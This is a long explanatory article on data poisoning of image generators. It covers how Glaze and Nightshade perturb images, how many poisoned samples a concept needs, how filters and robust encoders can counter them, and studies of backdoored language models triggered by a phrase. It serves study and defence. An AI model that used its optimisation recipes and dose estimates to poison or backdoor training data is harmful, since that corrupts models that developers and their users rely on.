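# Poisoned images in training data: how few are enough, and whether filtering can remove them

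## Poisoned training images and the pipeline they enter

Data poisoning means adding altered examples to a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. For a model that generates images from written prompts, an example is an image with its caption. The alteration is often a perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed so that a model processes the image differently while people see little or no difference. Developers collect most of their images from the open web, so anyone who can post a picture can try to poison a model.

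Many of the people who try are artists, and most of them use Glaze or Nightshade, two free tools from the University of Chicago. Glaze, released in March 2023, is meant to stop a model from copying an artist's style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, is meant to corrupt what a model learns about a concept, meaning a word or phrase such as "dog" or "cubism" that the model links with visual features. The University of Cambridge put combined downloads at almost nine million by mid-2025, though that figure does not measure how many altered images are online. The tools respond to artists' complaints that models train on their work without consent. The illustrator Paloma McClain told AFP, in TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, that she started using Glaze after learning that several models had trained on her art without credit or payment. *New Nightshade Tool Makes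 Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes a statement in which Nightshade's developers say they do not aim to break models, but want to make unlicensed training costly enough that buying licences becomes a real alternative. Ben Zhao, one of the computer scientists behind both tools, spoke of giving "a little bit of teeth to copyright" in the University of Chicago podcast episode *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*.

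Attackers use the same technique to make a model produce what they choose, or to make it unreliable. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a person with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a looser protest movement that wants to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless, at a large risk of collateral damage. The trainer has only a file and a caption, and may be unable to tell a protesting illustrator's file from a saboteur's.

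### One image on its way into a training set

Suppose an illustrator paints a dog asleep on a sofa, runs the file through Nightshade and posts it on her portfolio site. The image's alt-text, a short description for people who cannot see it, is "a dog asleep on a red sofa". *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which documents an open dataset built at the company Jasper Research, gives an unusually complete public account of what could happen next.

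MONET starts with 2.9 billion image-caption pairs. About 2.85 billion of them come from LAION and COYO, two huge lists of images and their alt-text captions drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team then dropped every LAION and COYO image that was below 512 by 512 pixels or scored below 5.0 on an automatic measure of visual appeal, which left roughly 91 million, about 3%. A finished painting at high resolution is likely to pass both filters, so this step probably raises the share of professional artwork in the pool.

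The team merged the survivors with smaller collections and some AI-generated images, and the pool then shrank much more slowly:

| Stage in MONET | What happens | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Sources combined, after removal of copies within each source | 121.1 million |
| Safety filtering | Sexual content goes, along with items flagged in LAION's own safety revision | 118.6 million |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies across the whole pool go | 111.5 million |
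| Domain filtering | Remaining small images, stock-photo sites and watermarked images go | 103.8 million |
| Recaptioning | Vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, write new captions | 103.8 million |
| Encoding | An image encoder turns each picture into a compact array of numbers | 103.8 million |

The dog painting would pass all of these filters unless it sat on a blocked site or carried a visible watermark. The filters check for small files, nudity, copies, watermarks and certain web addresses, but not for perturbations. If the illustrator had posted the painting in several places, deduplication would keep the copy with the best resolution and appeal score. The domain filter also doesn't establish whether the artist agreed to the painting's use, and Aubin and colleagues state that their exclusions are not legal clearance.

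An auditor's choice of where to add a check for poison depends heavily on how much computing the check would need. A check at the start has to process 2.9 billion pairs, compared with 104 million after domain filtering. MONET took about 175,000 GPU-hours to build (a GPU is the type of processor these models run on), and recaptioning accounted for about 79% of that.

### What the model learns from the pair

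Most of the models relevant here are latent diffusion models. Rombach and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to avoid the heavy computation of working on raw pixels. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family, is trained in two steps (*Reason out Your Layout*, 2023). The first step trains two networks, together called an autoencoder. The encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array $z = E(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. In this design, "image encoder" means $E$. The second step trains another network, the denoiser, on the latents.

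For each training pair the procedure picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into $z$, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$. The denoiser receives $z_t$, the noise level and a numerical version $c(y)$ of the caption $y$, and it has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to shrink the average squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

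When the noise is heavy, $z_t$ retains almost nothing of the picture, and the caption becomes the best clue to what was there. The denoiser can then lower its error only by learning which visual features tend to accompany which words. The words enter through cross-attention, in which each location in the image draws on the parts of the text relevant to it, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. To make a new picture, the finished model starts from pure random noise, removes the noise step by step, guided by a prompt, and decodes the result into pixels (*CoCoNO*, 2024).

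When the model trains on the dog painting, the denoiser receives only $E(x)$, not the painting itself. If the perturbation has moved $E(x)$ to where the latents of cat pictures usually lie, this training step makes the model associate the word "dog" slightly more with cat features. The caption is true, and a person who opens the file sees a dog. One such step has almost no effect, so the attack depends on enough steps that shift the model in the same direction.

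MONET's users can skip the encoding step because the dataset includes latents that its builders computed with the encoder of another image model, SANA. If they use these latents, the painting's latent is fixed before training begins. A team that encodes the same pixels with a different encoder may get a different latent, so it matters which encoder the artist's tool targeted.

CLIP, a separate model used at several points in this pipeline, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained the two together on image-caption pairs from the web so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched ones do not. The similarity between the two vectors is the alignment score. Dataset builders use it to remove captions that do not fit their images, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to produce $c(y)$. Aubin and colleagues found that even on clean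 data, the score tracks human judgement poorly for long captions, because CLIP cuts text off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

CLIP's image encoder and the autoencoder's encoder $E$ are separate networks with different functions, and a perturbation that badly distorts the output of one may distort the other's output much less.

### From scratch, continued training, fine-tuning

How much the dog painting matters depends on how the trainer uses it. Suppose the illustrator has perturbed 20 paintings and all of them reach MONET. If a team trains a model from scratch on the full dataset, about one in five million training images is one of those paintings. If someone instead takes a base model, which has already been trained for general use, and fine-tunes it on only those 20 paintings to get pictures in her style, every image in the fine-tuning set is perturbed.

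In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) address fine-tuning, which can teach a model to mimic an artist from samples of the artist's work. Home users do this with ordinary fine-tuning or with LoRA, which takes less computing because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In Scientific American's example, a model trained on images treated with Glaze might mistake a bubbly, cartoonish style for something more like Picasso's cubism, and so fail to copy it. This works only if the model has to learn the style from the treated images. The University of Chicago team says on its page that Glaze does little or nothing for styles that base models already contain, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's.

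Nightshade is meant for large training runs, where a single artist's share of the data seems too small to matter. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) note that traditional poisoning attacks typically needed poison approaching 20% of the training set, which would be about 21 million images for a dataset of MONET's size. Nightshade avoids this by exploiting concept sparsity, meaning that only a small part of a large dataset concerns any one concept. An attack on "dog" therefore competes only with the dog images.

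Continued training falls between the two. A company takes a base model and trains it further on a large batch of new data. The batch may be far smaller than the original dataset, so a given number of poisoned images makes up more of it. But the model has already learned to link the word "dog" to images of dogs, and the poison has to displace that link rather than just distort it as it forms, as it would in a fresh model. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each model.

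Nightshade and Glaze are not interchangeable. The University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists whose style someone might copy not to post images treated only with Nightshade. At release, it told artists who wanted to use both tools to apply Nightshade first, then Glaze, and to expect more visible artefacts.

### Kinds of poisoning

People often confuse poisoning with adversarial examples, which made perturbations familiar. An adversarial example is an altered input that makes a finished model produce a wrong output without changing the model. Poisoning happens during training and changes the weights, so the damage appears later, on prompts unrelated to the altered file. NIST also distinguishes training-time attacks from deployment-time attacks. A Nightshade image is both an adversarial example and a poison. The autoencoder is usually finished before the image arrives,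 so the image makes the encoder produce a wrong encoding without changing the encoder. Training the denoiser on that encoding then poisons the denoiser.

Poisoned samples also differ in whether the caption fits the image. A dirty-label sample pairs an image with a caption that visibly does not fit, such as a photograph of a cat with the words "a dog on a sofa". Anyone can make one without special software, but the mismatch is easy to see. An alignment score may also catch it, and recaptioning would replace the false caption. A clean-label sample keeps a fitting caption and hides the change in the pixels, as the illustrator's painting does. NIST instead defines clean-label attacks as those in which the attacker cannot choose the label, and says that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned samples but are more realistic.

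An attacker's most selective aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. The first example, BadNets (2017), targeted image classifiers. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to one target class, and the trained model then assigned any picture with the patch to that class. To use a backdoor, the attacker must later put the trigger in the model's input. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

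Corrupting a concept needs no trigger. Every user who types "dog" gets corrupted output, which suits an artist who will never use the finished model. The closest category in NIST's taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning, which targets a whole group of inputs and needs more poisoned samples as that group grows. NIST also cites an impossibility result for defending against it. That work concerns predictive models, not image generators, so it applies here at best by analogy.

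General degradation makes the model worse at everything. It is also the hardest to hide, because ordinary quality measures usually drop. A model that fails only on "dog" can still do well on a broad test with few dogs.

### Measuring attacks and filters

Attack success rate is the share of test outputs in which the poisoned model either produces what the attacker wanted or fails to produce what the prompt asked for, depending on the definition. If the attacker wants "dog" to produce cats, a smeared brown shape counts as a success only under the second definition. Clean models also fail on some prompts, so the rate means little without a clean model's failure rate on the same prompts. For a backdoor, the test prompts have to contain the trigger, and a second set without it shows whether the model works normally otherwise.

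A filter needs three numbers. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned, and unlike the other two it depends on how common poison is. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a fraction $p$ of poison in the data,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

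A filter with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has 90% precision on a test set that is half poison. On a million scraped images of which 1,000 are poisoned, the same filter catches 900 of the poisoned images but also flags 99,900 clean ones, so its precision falls below 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises precision only to about 8%.

That may be tolerable, depending on what the trainer does with the flagged images. A trainer with data to spare can delete all 100,800 and lose a tenth of the collection, although some kinds of image, such as heavily textured paintings, could be lost disproportionately if the filter tends to flag them. A trainer who wants to check the flagged files by hand, perhaps to find out which artists object, has to look through 111 clean images for every poisoned one.

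## How Glaze and Nightshade change an image

Glaze and Nightshade solve nearly the same optimisation problem. Each tool takes the artist's image and an unpublished second image, the guide. It then searches for small pixel changes that bring the features an image encoder computes for the artwork close to those of the guide. Glaze's guide shows the same scene in another style, while Nightshade's shows something else, such as a cat when the artwork shows a dog.

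### The objective and the visibility budget

Write $x$ for the artwork, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $g$ for the guide and $F$ for the image encoder. In the Nightshade paper, as in the Glaze paper before it, Shan and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(g)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\, x+\delta) - p,\; 0\big)$$

The first term, the squared feature distance, is the sum of the squared differences between the two arrays of numbers that $F$ produces. For a latent diffusion model, $F$ is the autoencoder's encoder $E$. *RAPID* (2026) uses Glaze and Nightshade as baselines and implements them the same way, by matching latents from a stand-in encoder.

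The second term limits visible damage. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures through the features of a pretrained vision network, and researchers use it because it matches human judgement better than a pixel-by-pixel difference. Identical pictures score 0. The budget $p$ is the score at which the penalty starts, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With a budget of 0.07, a perturbation that scores 0.05 adds no penalty, while one that scores 0.09 adds $0.02\alpha$. The optimiser can therefore use the whole budget without penalty, and it can also exceed the budget slightly because the penalty is not a hard limit.

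At each step, the tool calculates how the objective would change if each pixel value rose slightly, then adjusts all the pixel values a little to lower the objective. Both papers use 500 steps. For Nightshade, Shan and colleagues set the budget to 0.07 and cropped images to 512 by 512 pixels. Making one poisoned image took 94 seconds on average on an Nvidia Titan RTX, a high-end desktop graphics card, so 100 would take a little over two and a half hours. Glaze took about 1.2 minutes per image on the same card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary Intel processor.

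Glaze has a tighter budget of 0.05, chosen according to what artists would tolerate. Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists pairs of original and treated artworks, and more than 92% were willing to post the treated version at that setting. Almost a third would still have posted images at 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible. Artists judged the protection successful in 93.3% of ratings at 0.05 and 96.1% at 0.2, so the higher budget would have added little protection. The budget also doesn't fully predict what people notice, since the University of Chicago team warns that Glaze's changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

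The same setting also protects some pictures better than others. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) applied six protection methods to 300 artworks at nine strengths each, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the results. Under identical settings, protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated fine-tuning runs on one artwork. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. The study didn't test Glaze or Nightshade, but some of the six methods also work by shifting the encoder's output, so these two tools probably have the same problem.

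### Glaze: the same picture in another style

An encoder for image generation has to preserve enough information to rebuild the picture, so its features mix style with objects, positions and colours. Earlier tools that hid faces from recognition systems changed features in any direction that prevented recognition. Shan and colleagues found that two of these tools, Fawkes and LowKey, could not prevent style mimicry even with highly visible changes, and concluded that most of the perturbation went into features unrelated to style. Separating out the style features by formula isn't practical because Impressionism, for example, probably depends more on colour and cubism more on shape.

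Glaze gets around this with style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture in a different style but keeps its subject and layout roughly the same. The procedure has three steps.

1. **Choose a target style.** Glaze averages the features of the artist's own works and does the same for works in each candidate style. There were 1,119 candidates in the paper's tests. It keeps those whose distance from the artist's average falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles and picks one at random.
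2. **Make the guide.** A style-transfer model, in these tests Stable Diffusion, repaints the artwork in the target style.
3. **Compute the perturbation.** The optimisation above moves the original's features toward those of the repainted copy.

The percentile band rules out targets that are too close. Fauvism and impressionism are distinct styles, but many people can't tell them apart, so a shift from one to the other might not visibly spoil a forgery. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, give the reason for the upper limit: a very distant target would need too much visible noise. (They also write that Glaze maximises the distance between artwork and guide. That is a slip, as the objective minimises it.)

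Because the artwork and its repainted copy share their content, their features differ mostly in style, so the optimiser uses the limited changes it can make to the image to shift its style. Someone who fine-tunes on the treated works then teaches the model to link the artist's name with the target style. Even a partial shift is enough, because image generators produce a continuous range of outputs. The result is a blend, such as Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes in a realist portrait, which is useless to someone who wants a convincing copy. Shan and colleagues advise an artist to use one target for all her work, so that every picture shifts the model towards the same style.

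The artists counted the protection as successful whether the imitation had a different style or was just a poor picture, so the 93% figure covers both outcomes and does not measure how often the model learned the target style.

### Nightshade: a dog with a cat's features

Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs. In the Nightshade paper's notation, "dog" is the concept $C$ under attack and "cat" is the destination concept $A$.

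The attacker first needs captions that strongly express "dog". She starts with a pool of ordinary image-caption pairs about dogs and uses a model's text encoder to turn each caption, and the word "dog", into a vector. The vector for "a photo of a dog" should be closer to the vector for "dog" than the vector for a caption that mentions a dog at the end of a list of furniture. Shan and colleagues keep the 5,000 closest captions and randomly draw the number they need, so that a defender who repeats the procedure won't get the same list. But their experimental pool held only 5,000 samples, so it isn't clear how selective this step was.

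Next she makes the guides, which the paper calls anchor images. She prompts an open model such as Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with "a photo of cat" once for each poisoned sample she needs. To attack an art style, she would instead use the prompt "a painting in style of" followed by the name of the destination style.

For each chosen caption, she then takes the real dog photograph that came with it, pairs it with an unused cat anchor and runs the 500 steps. The caption still fits the picture, but its features have moved toward those of a cat.

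With enough such samples in the training data, the prompt "a large dog driving a car" produces an image of a cat driving a car. Shan and colleagues also compared cross-attention maps from clean and poisoned versions of Stable Diffusion 2. In the clean model, the region highlighted for "hat" is shaped like a hat. After 200 poisoned samples with "banana" as the destination, that region is shaped like a banana. The poisoning therefore changes the link between word and image, as it was designed to do.

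#### Why one sample counts for more

A model learns about dogs inefficiently from an ordinary web photograph of one. The dog may be half hidden behind a chair, and the caption may be mostly about the chair. Training on the photograph changes the model's weights partly in a direction common to all dog pictures and partly in a direction specific to that file. Over many files, the common changes add up and the rest largely cancel, so much of each file's influence is lost.

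Nightshade's three choices reduce that loss. Focused captions direct the change almost entirely at the word "dog". A single destination makes every sample change the model in the same direction. Anchors generated by a model show cats in the form that the model already represents most readily, so it only has to learn to attach the word "dog" to that form.

Shan and colleagues have some evidence that this matters. They needed about 100 samples to attack a concept with Nightshade, but 800 with Glaze's method, which is about as many as with plainly mislabelled images. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

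The illustrator with her sleeping dog is in a weaker position than these experimenters because she can't pick the best captions from a large pool. She has one painting, and its caption, "a dog asleep on a red sofa", describes a sofa as well as a dog. If she moves her dog toward a cat while another artist moves his toward a toaster, their images pull the model in different directions. The paper suggests that content owners could coordinate on shared terms, and the argument about aligned samples implies that they would also need to agree on what to move their images toward.

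### Mist and the denoising process

Chumeng Liang and Xiaoyu Wu released a third tool, Mist, in 2023. It serves the same purpose as Glaze. According to Martin and colleagues, Mist computes its perturbation through the denoising steps to find changes that lead training toward unlikely or unstable ways of removing noise. They add that it leaves more visible traces than Glaze.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) explains why an attack on denoising can spoil fine-tuning. The perturbation causes systematic errors in the model's noise predictions. Fine-tuning corrects for these errors, and the correction appears as a defect in every image the model generates. This works best if all the protected images cause the same pattern of error, which is similar to Nightshade's argument for consistency.

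Mist may rely less on this mechanism than the description suggests. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected artworks and scored how closely its output matched each artist's style. The score was 0.379 for unprotected art. AdvDM, which targets only the denoising process, barely lowered it, to 0.359. Mist lowered it to 0.263, close to the 0.254 of PhotoGuard, which targets the encoder. Most likely, much of Mist's effect also comes from targeting the encoder.

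### What each tool assumes about the trainer

The two Chicago tools are designed for artists who control different amounts of the training data. Glaze is designed for cases where most of the 10 to 20 images used for fine-tuning carry the perturbation. Nightshade is designed for cases where only a few of a concept's training images do, because the artist doesn't know which websites a company will scrape, or when.

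| | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|
| Expected training | Fine-tuning on one artist's work | Training from scratch or continued training |
| Share of treated images | Most of a small set | A few among many clean ones |
| Guide | The artwork in another style | A generated image of an unrelated concept |
| Intended damage | The copy of one artist's style fails | The concept fails for every user |

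When Shan and colleagues applied Glaze to only a quarter of an artist's images, participants still judged the protection successful in 87.2% of ratings. This matters to established artists, who usually have years of untreated work online. Just over 40% of surveyed artists with work already online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total within a year.

In either case, the artist needs an open model on which to run the optimisation, but no access to the trainer's systems. However, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* that a protected image is fixed once she posts it, while anyone who downloads it can choose any model, including one that didn't exist when she posted it.

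### Dependence on the encoder

A later choice of model can undo the perturbation's effect because the objective depends on $F$. At each of the 500 steps, the optimiser uses $F$'s weights to determine the direction of change, so it finds pixel patterns to which $F$ is unusually sensitive. Another encoder may respond much less to the same patterns.

The encoder is highly sensitive to these changes. *CAT* (2025) compares nine protection methods with random noise, limiting both to changes of at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per colour value. All nine moved the encoder's output further than the noise did. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that an attack is much weaker when it cannot work through the encoder and has to disturb the denoiser directly.

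Encoders trained for similar work share some weaknesses. When Shan and colleagues computed Glaze perturbations on encoders with a different design from the imitator's, and in one case different training data too, artists still judged the protection successful in over 90% of ratings. Nightshade also kept most of its effect when poisoned images made using one of the four models in its paper were used to train another. But all of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

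Deliberate changes to an encoder can remove much of the effect. Zhao and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder for about an hour on some 2,000 ordinary images with random noise added, none of them protected. With the new encoder, edits of Mist-treated pictures strayed less than half as far from edits of the clean originals as they had before. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, had an easier task, because they trained on matching clean and treated copies of 73 Monet paintings. Earlier training had made their encoder react strongly to Mist, but it ended up less affected than the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 encoder.

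Both of those experiments concern image editing, not training. The closest evidence on Nightshade itself comes from *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), in which a more robust encoder kept the attack's success rate low at every poisoning level tested. The same encoder could also reconstruct Glaze and Mist images that were difficult for the standard one.

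#### Newer models

There is much less evidence for models released in 2025 and 2026. *VOID* (2026) compares five Stable Diffusion encoders by how much a change in the input can alter the main part of the output. The encoder of Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.63, close to the 0.67 of version 1, so it doesn't look much harder to disturb. But the measure covers only the size of the response, so a perturbation computed for version 1 may still change the image in a direction that barely affects version 3's encoder.

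Perturbations can carry over well between models in the same family. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted editing about as much in version 2.0, provided nobody cleaned the images first. These perturbations were far more visible than Glaze's, with LPIPS scores between 0.26 and 0.46, so subtler ones might not carry over as well. Protections carried over less well across model designs. Zhao and colleagues adapted three protections to Step1X-Edit, an editor built on the transformer design that many newer image models use, and report that such protections can weaken when a different transformer model processes the picture.

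Artists' tools could target newer encoders directly. *BlurGuard* (2025) already computes protections against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, two transformer-based models from 2024. Much of the research still uses older models. Park and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL. Kang and colleagues, who studied 300 artworks, left open whether their findings hold for protections designed for Flux and Qwen-Image. There seems to be no published test of Glaze or Nightshade on the encoder of a model released in 2025 or 2026.

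A trainer can run a preliminary test on one pipeline without waiting for that research. She can treat a few dozen of her own images with Nightshade, encode the clean and treated copies with the pipeline's encoder, and check whether Nightshade shifts the encodings further than equally strong random noise does. For MONET's ready-made latents, that encoder is SANA's. If Nightshade shifts the encodings no further than the noise, it probably has little effect on that pipeline. If it shifts them much further, only a training run can show whether the model also learns the wrong thing.

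## Estimating how many poisoned images are enough

Each concept appears in only a small fraction of the training images, a property called concept sparsity. Whether 300 poisoned images are many or few therefore depends on how many clean images show the same concept, not on the size of the whole dataset.

### How much clean data a concept has

For the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues measured how common each concept is in LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used training set of 600 million image-caption pairs. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept and counted the captions that contain it. Over 92% of concepts each appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. "Dog" is more common, at about 0.1%, or 600,000 images.

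Counting a single word misses some of the relevant images, because a picture captioned "husky puppy" also affects what a model learns about dogs. Shan and colleagues therefore used CLIP's text encoder to turn each noun into a vector, and counted two nouns as related if their vectors were closer than a threshold based on the distances between synonyms. With related words included, more than 92% of concepts still each account for less than 0.2% of the dataset, or 1.2 million images. The increase varies widely between words. "Alien" rises only from 0.0087% to 0.012%, while "sculpture" rises about thirtyfold, from 0.032% to 0.98%. In attacks on 15 objects, success correlated strongly with the wider count but only weakly with the single-word count, so an auditor should use the wider one.

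According to the paper's abstract, each concept has thousands of training images. This is true of the small model the team trained from scratch, which had an average of 2,260 per concept. The pretrained base models had an average of 986,000 related images for each of the same concepts.

### What the Nightshade experiments measured

Shan and colleagues tested both training from scratch and continued training. They trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of web images. Each run took eight days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. For continued training, they updated Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, another open image model, on 100,000 pairs from LAION. (The appendix gives 50,000 instead.)

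They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). For each one, they generated 1,000 images from the poisoned model with prompts such as "a photo of a dog", and used CLIP to classify each image as one of the 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack counted as successful if CLIP chose anything other than "dog", whether or not the image showed a cat. With clean models, CLIP chose something other than the prompted concept less than 8% of the time.

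| Poison | Model | Samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | From scratch, 1 million pairs | 500 | 77% |
| Dirty-label | From scratch, 1 million pairs | 1,000 | 92% |
| Dirty-label | The three base models | 750 | 85% |
| Dirty-label | The three base models | 1,000 | Over 90% |
| Nightshade | All four models | 50 | 70–80% |
| Nightshade | All four models | 200 | Over 84% |
| Nightshade | SDXL | 100 / 200 / 300 | 85% / 96% / 97% |

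Glaze's method needed about 800 samples, which is within the dirty-label range. Small differences in the table don't mean much, since another test in the same paper gives 91% for SDXL at 200 Nightshade samples.

The success rate also understates the damage from small numbers of poisoned samples. Some images from a poisoned model still passed as dogs but had six legs. When people rated the images that CLIP had classified correctly, they found only 40% of them usable after 25 poisoned samples and 20% after 50. Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, at least with dirty-label poison. Shan and colleagues think this is because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it.

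The base models had trained on over 400 times as many clean images of each concept as the small model had, yet 1,000 dirty-label samples worked about equally well on both. The likely reason is that continued training doesn't include the old images. If an average concept accounts for 986,000 of roughly 600 million pairs, or 0.16%, then 100,000 new pairs contain only about 160 images related to it, which is fewer than 200 poisoned samples.

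The same arithmetic helps explain why later clean data dilutes the poison so slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then trained it on another 200,000 random clean pairs. The attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Those pairs probably included only about 330 images related to the concept.

An attack on one concept also affects related words, and attacks on enough concepts can ruin the whole model, but that takes far more poison than an attack on one concept. Shan and colleagues severely damaged SDXL with 100 poisoned samples for each of 250 concepts. Those 25,000 samples would make up a fifth of the training data if they were added to the usual 100,000 clean pairs.

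### Poison made for one model and used on another

An artist rarely knows which model will train on her work. Shan and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of the model used to compute the perturbation and the model trained on the perturbed images, with 200 samples each time. The success rate ranged from 87% to 96% when the two models were the same and from 72% to 90% when they differed.

Images computed on SDXL transferred best, succeeding 85% to 90% of the time on the other three models, compared with 72% to 79% for images computed on the small model, which transferred worst. Shan and colleagues suggest that SDXL, as the stronger model, extracts more general features. In the worst pairing, 200 mismatched samples had about the same effect as 50 matched ones, so an estimate for a real pipeline should allow for needing about four times as many samples. A newer model could require even more.

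### From 2% to 12,000 dogs

To find out how the required dose grows, Shan and colleagues returned to the model trained on 1 million pairs. They added more clean images related to the target concept and checked how many Nightshade samples the attack then needed to succeed 90% of the time. The number rose in a straight line. On average it came to 2% of the related clean data:

$$N_{\text{poison}} \approx 0.02 \times N_{\text{related clean}}$$

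The average concept in that model has 2,260 clean images, so the formula gives 45 poisoned samples. In the main tests, 50 samples achieved only 70% to 80% success, so the formula may slightly underestimate the number needed for small concepts.

The formula gives 12,000 poisoned images for the 600,000 images in LAION-Aesthetic with "dog" in the caption, or 0.002% of the whole dataset. At 94 seconds per image, one desktop graphics card could make them in about 13 days. However, the figure of 12,000 is extrapolated from a model trained on 1 million pairs to a dataset 600 times as large, and no experiment has tested it at that scale.

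The true number for "dog" is probably higher even if the 2% figure holds, because the figure refers to all related images and 600,000 counts only one word. The choice of count makes a large difference for some concepts:

| Concept | Images with the word | Related images | 2% of related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 52,000 | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| anime | 162,000 | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 | 12,500 |
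| sculpture | 192,000 | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| portrait | 1.0 million | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

An attacker would need about 3,800 images to corrupt "sculpture" by the single-word count, and 118,000 by the wider count. A small community of artists could plausibly supply enough images to corrupt "alien" or "anime". Corrupting "portrait" seems to require a mass campaign whose members agree on a destination concept.

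### Repeats on newer models

No independent group seems to have published a replication of these counts on an image model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is the 2025 work on smooth robust encoders, which tested Nightshade at several doses, but to evaluate a defence. Martin and colleagues, who analysed the structure of protective perturbations in late 2025, relied on the original paper for Nightshade's effect on related concepts. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which covers a different attack on image models, notes that dirty-label attacks on text-to-image models have mostly targeted fine-tuning. There is therefore especially little evidence on training from scratch.

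Cost is no longer a good reason for the gap. To study how unsafe training images affect output, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained an image model with 1.2 billion parameters from scratch many times, on datasets of up to 8 million images. The main runs used eight H100 GPUs. If 0.1% of the images in an 8-million-image dataset showed dogs, there would be 8,000 dog images, and the 2% formula would predict 90% success with 160 Nightshade samples. Someone with similar equipment could test that prediction directly. LAION-Aesthetic would still be 75 times larger than the dataset in that experiment, compared with 600 times larger at present.

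### When the count matters and when the proportion does

The 2% figure seems to conflict with well-known results on other models, in which the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Souly and colleagues also found that the amount of clean data made little difference in fine-tuning.

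*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, generalizes this to claim that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters rather than their rate. That claim is too broad, because these experiments concern backdoors.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attributes a poison's influence to how often its pattern occurs and how strongly the samples that carry it reinforce one another. The influence should also depend on what the model learns about that pattern from clean data. A trigger phrase that the attacker invented occurs nowhere in the clean text, so however much clean text the developer adds, the model sees no examples of the trigger followed by anything but gibberish. The word "dog", by contrast, occurs in hundreds of thousands of clean captions, and each one pushes the model back towards real dogs. So the success of a backdoor can depend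 on the number of poisoned samples, while the success of an attack on a common concept depends on their proportion.

#### Triggers in image models

Work on CLIP-style models fits this explanation. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) first tried to make a model misclassify one particular photograph by pairing it with captions that described something else. Adding three of these pairs to a dataset of 3 million was enough for a 40% success rate. Little in the clean data could offset them, since no clean pair contained that photograph.

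Carlini and Terzis then built a backdoor with a small checkerboard patch as the trigger. They needed 300 poisoned images out of 3 million to reach a 50% success rate, probably because the model had to learn to react to the patch on any picture. When they kept 300 poisoned images and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million images, the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With only 75 poisoned images, it weakened once the dataset passed 1 million. A constant number of poisoned images therefore works only if it is comfortably above some minimum, which may rise with dataset size.

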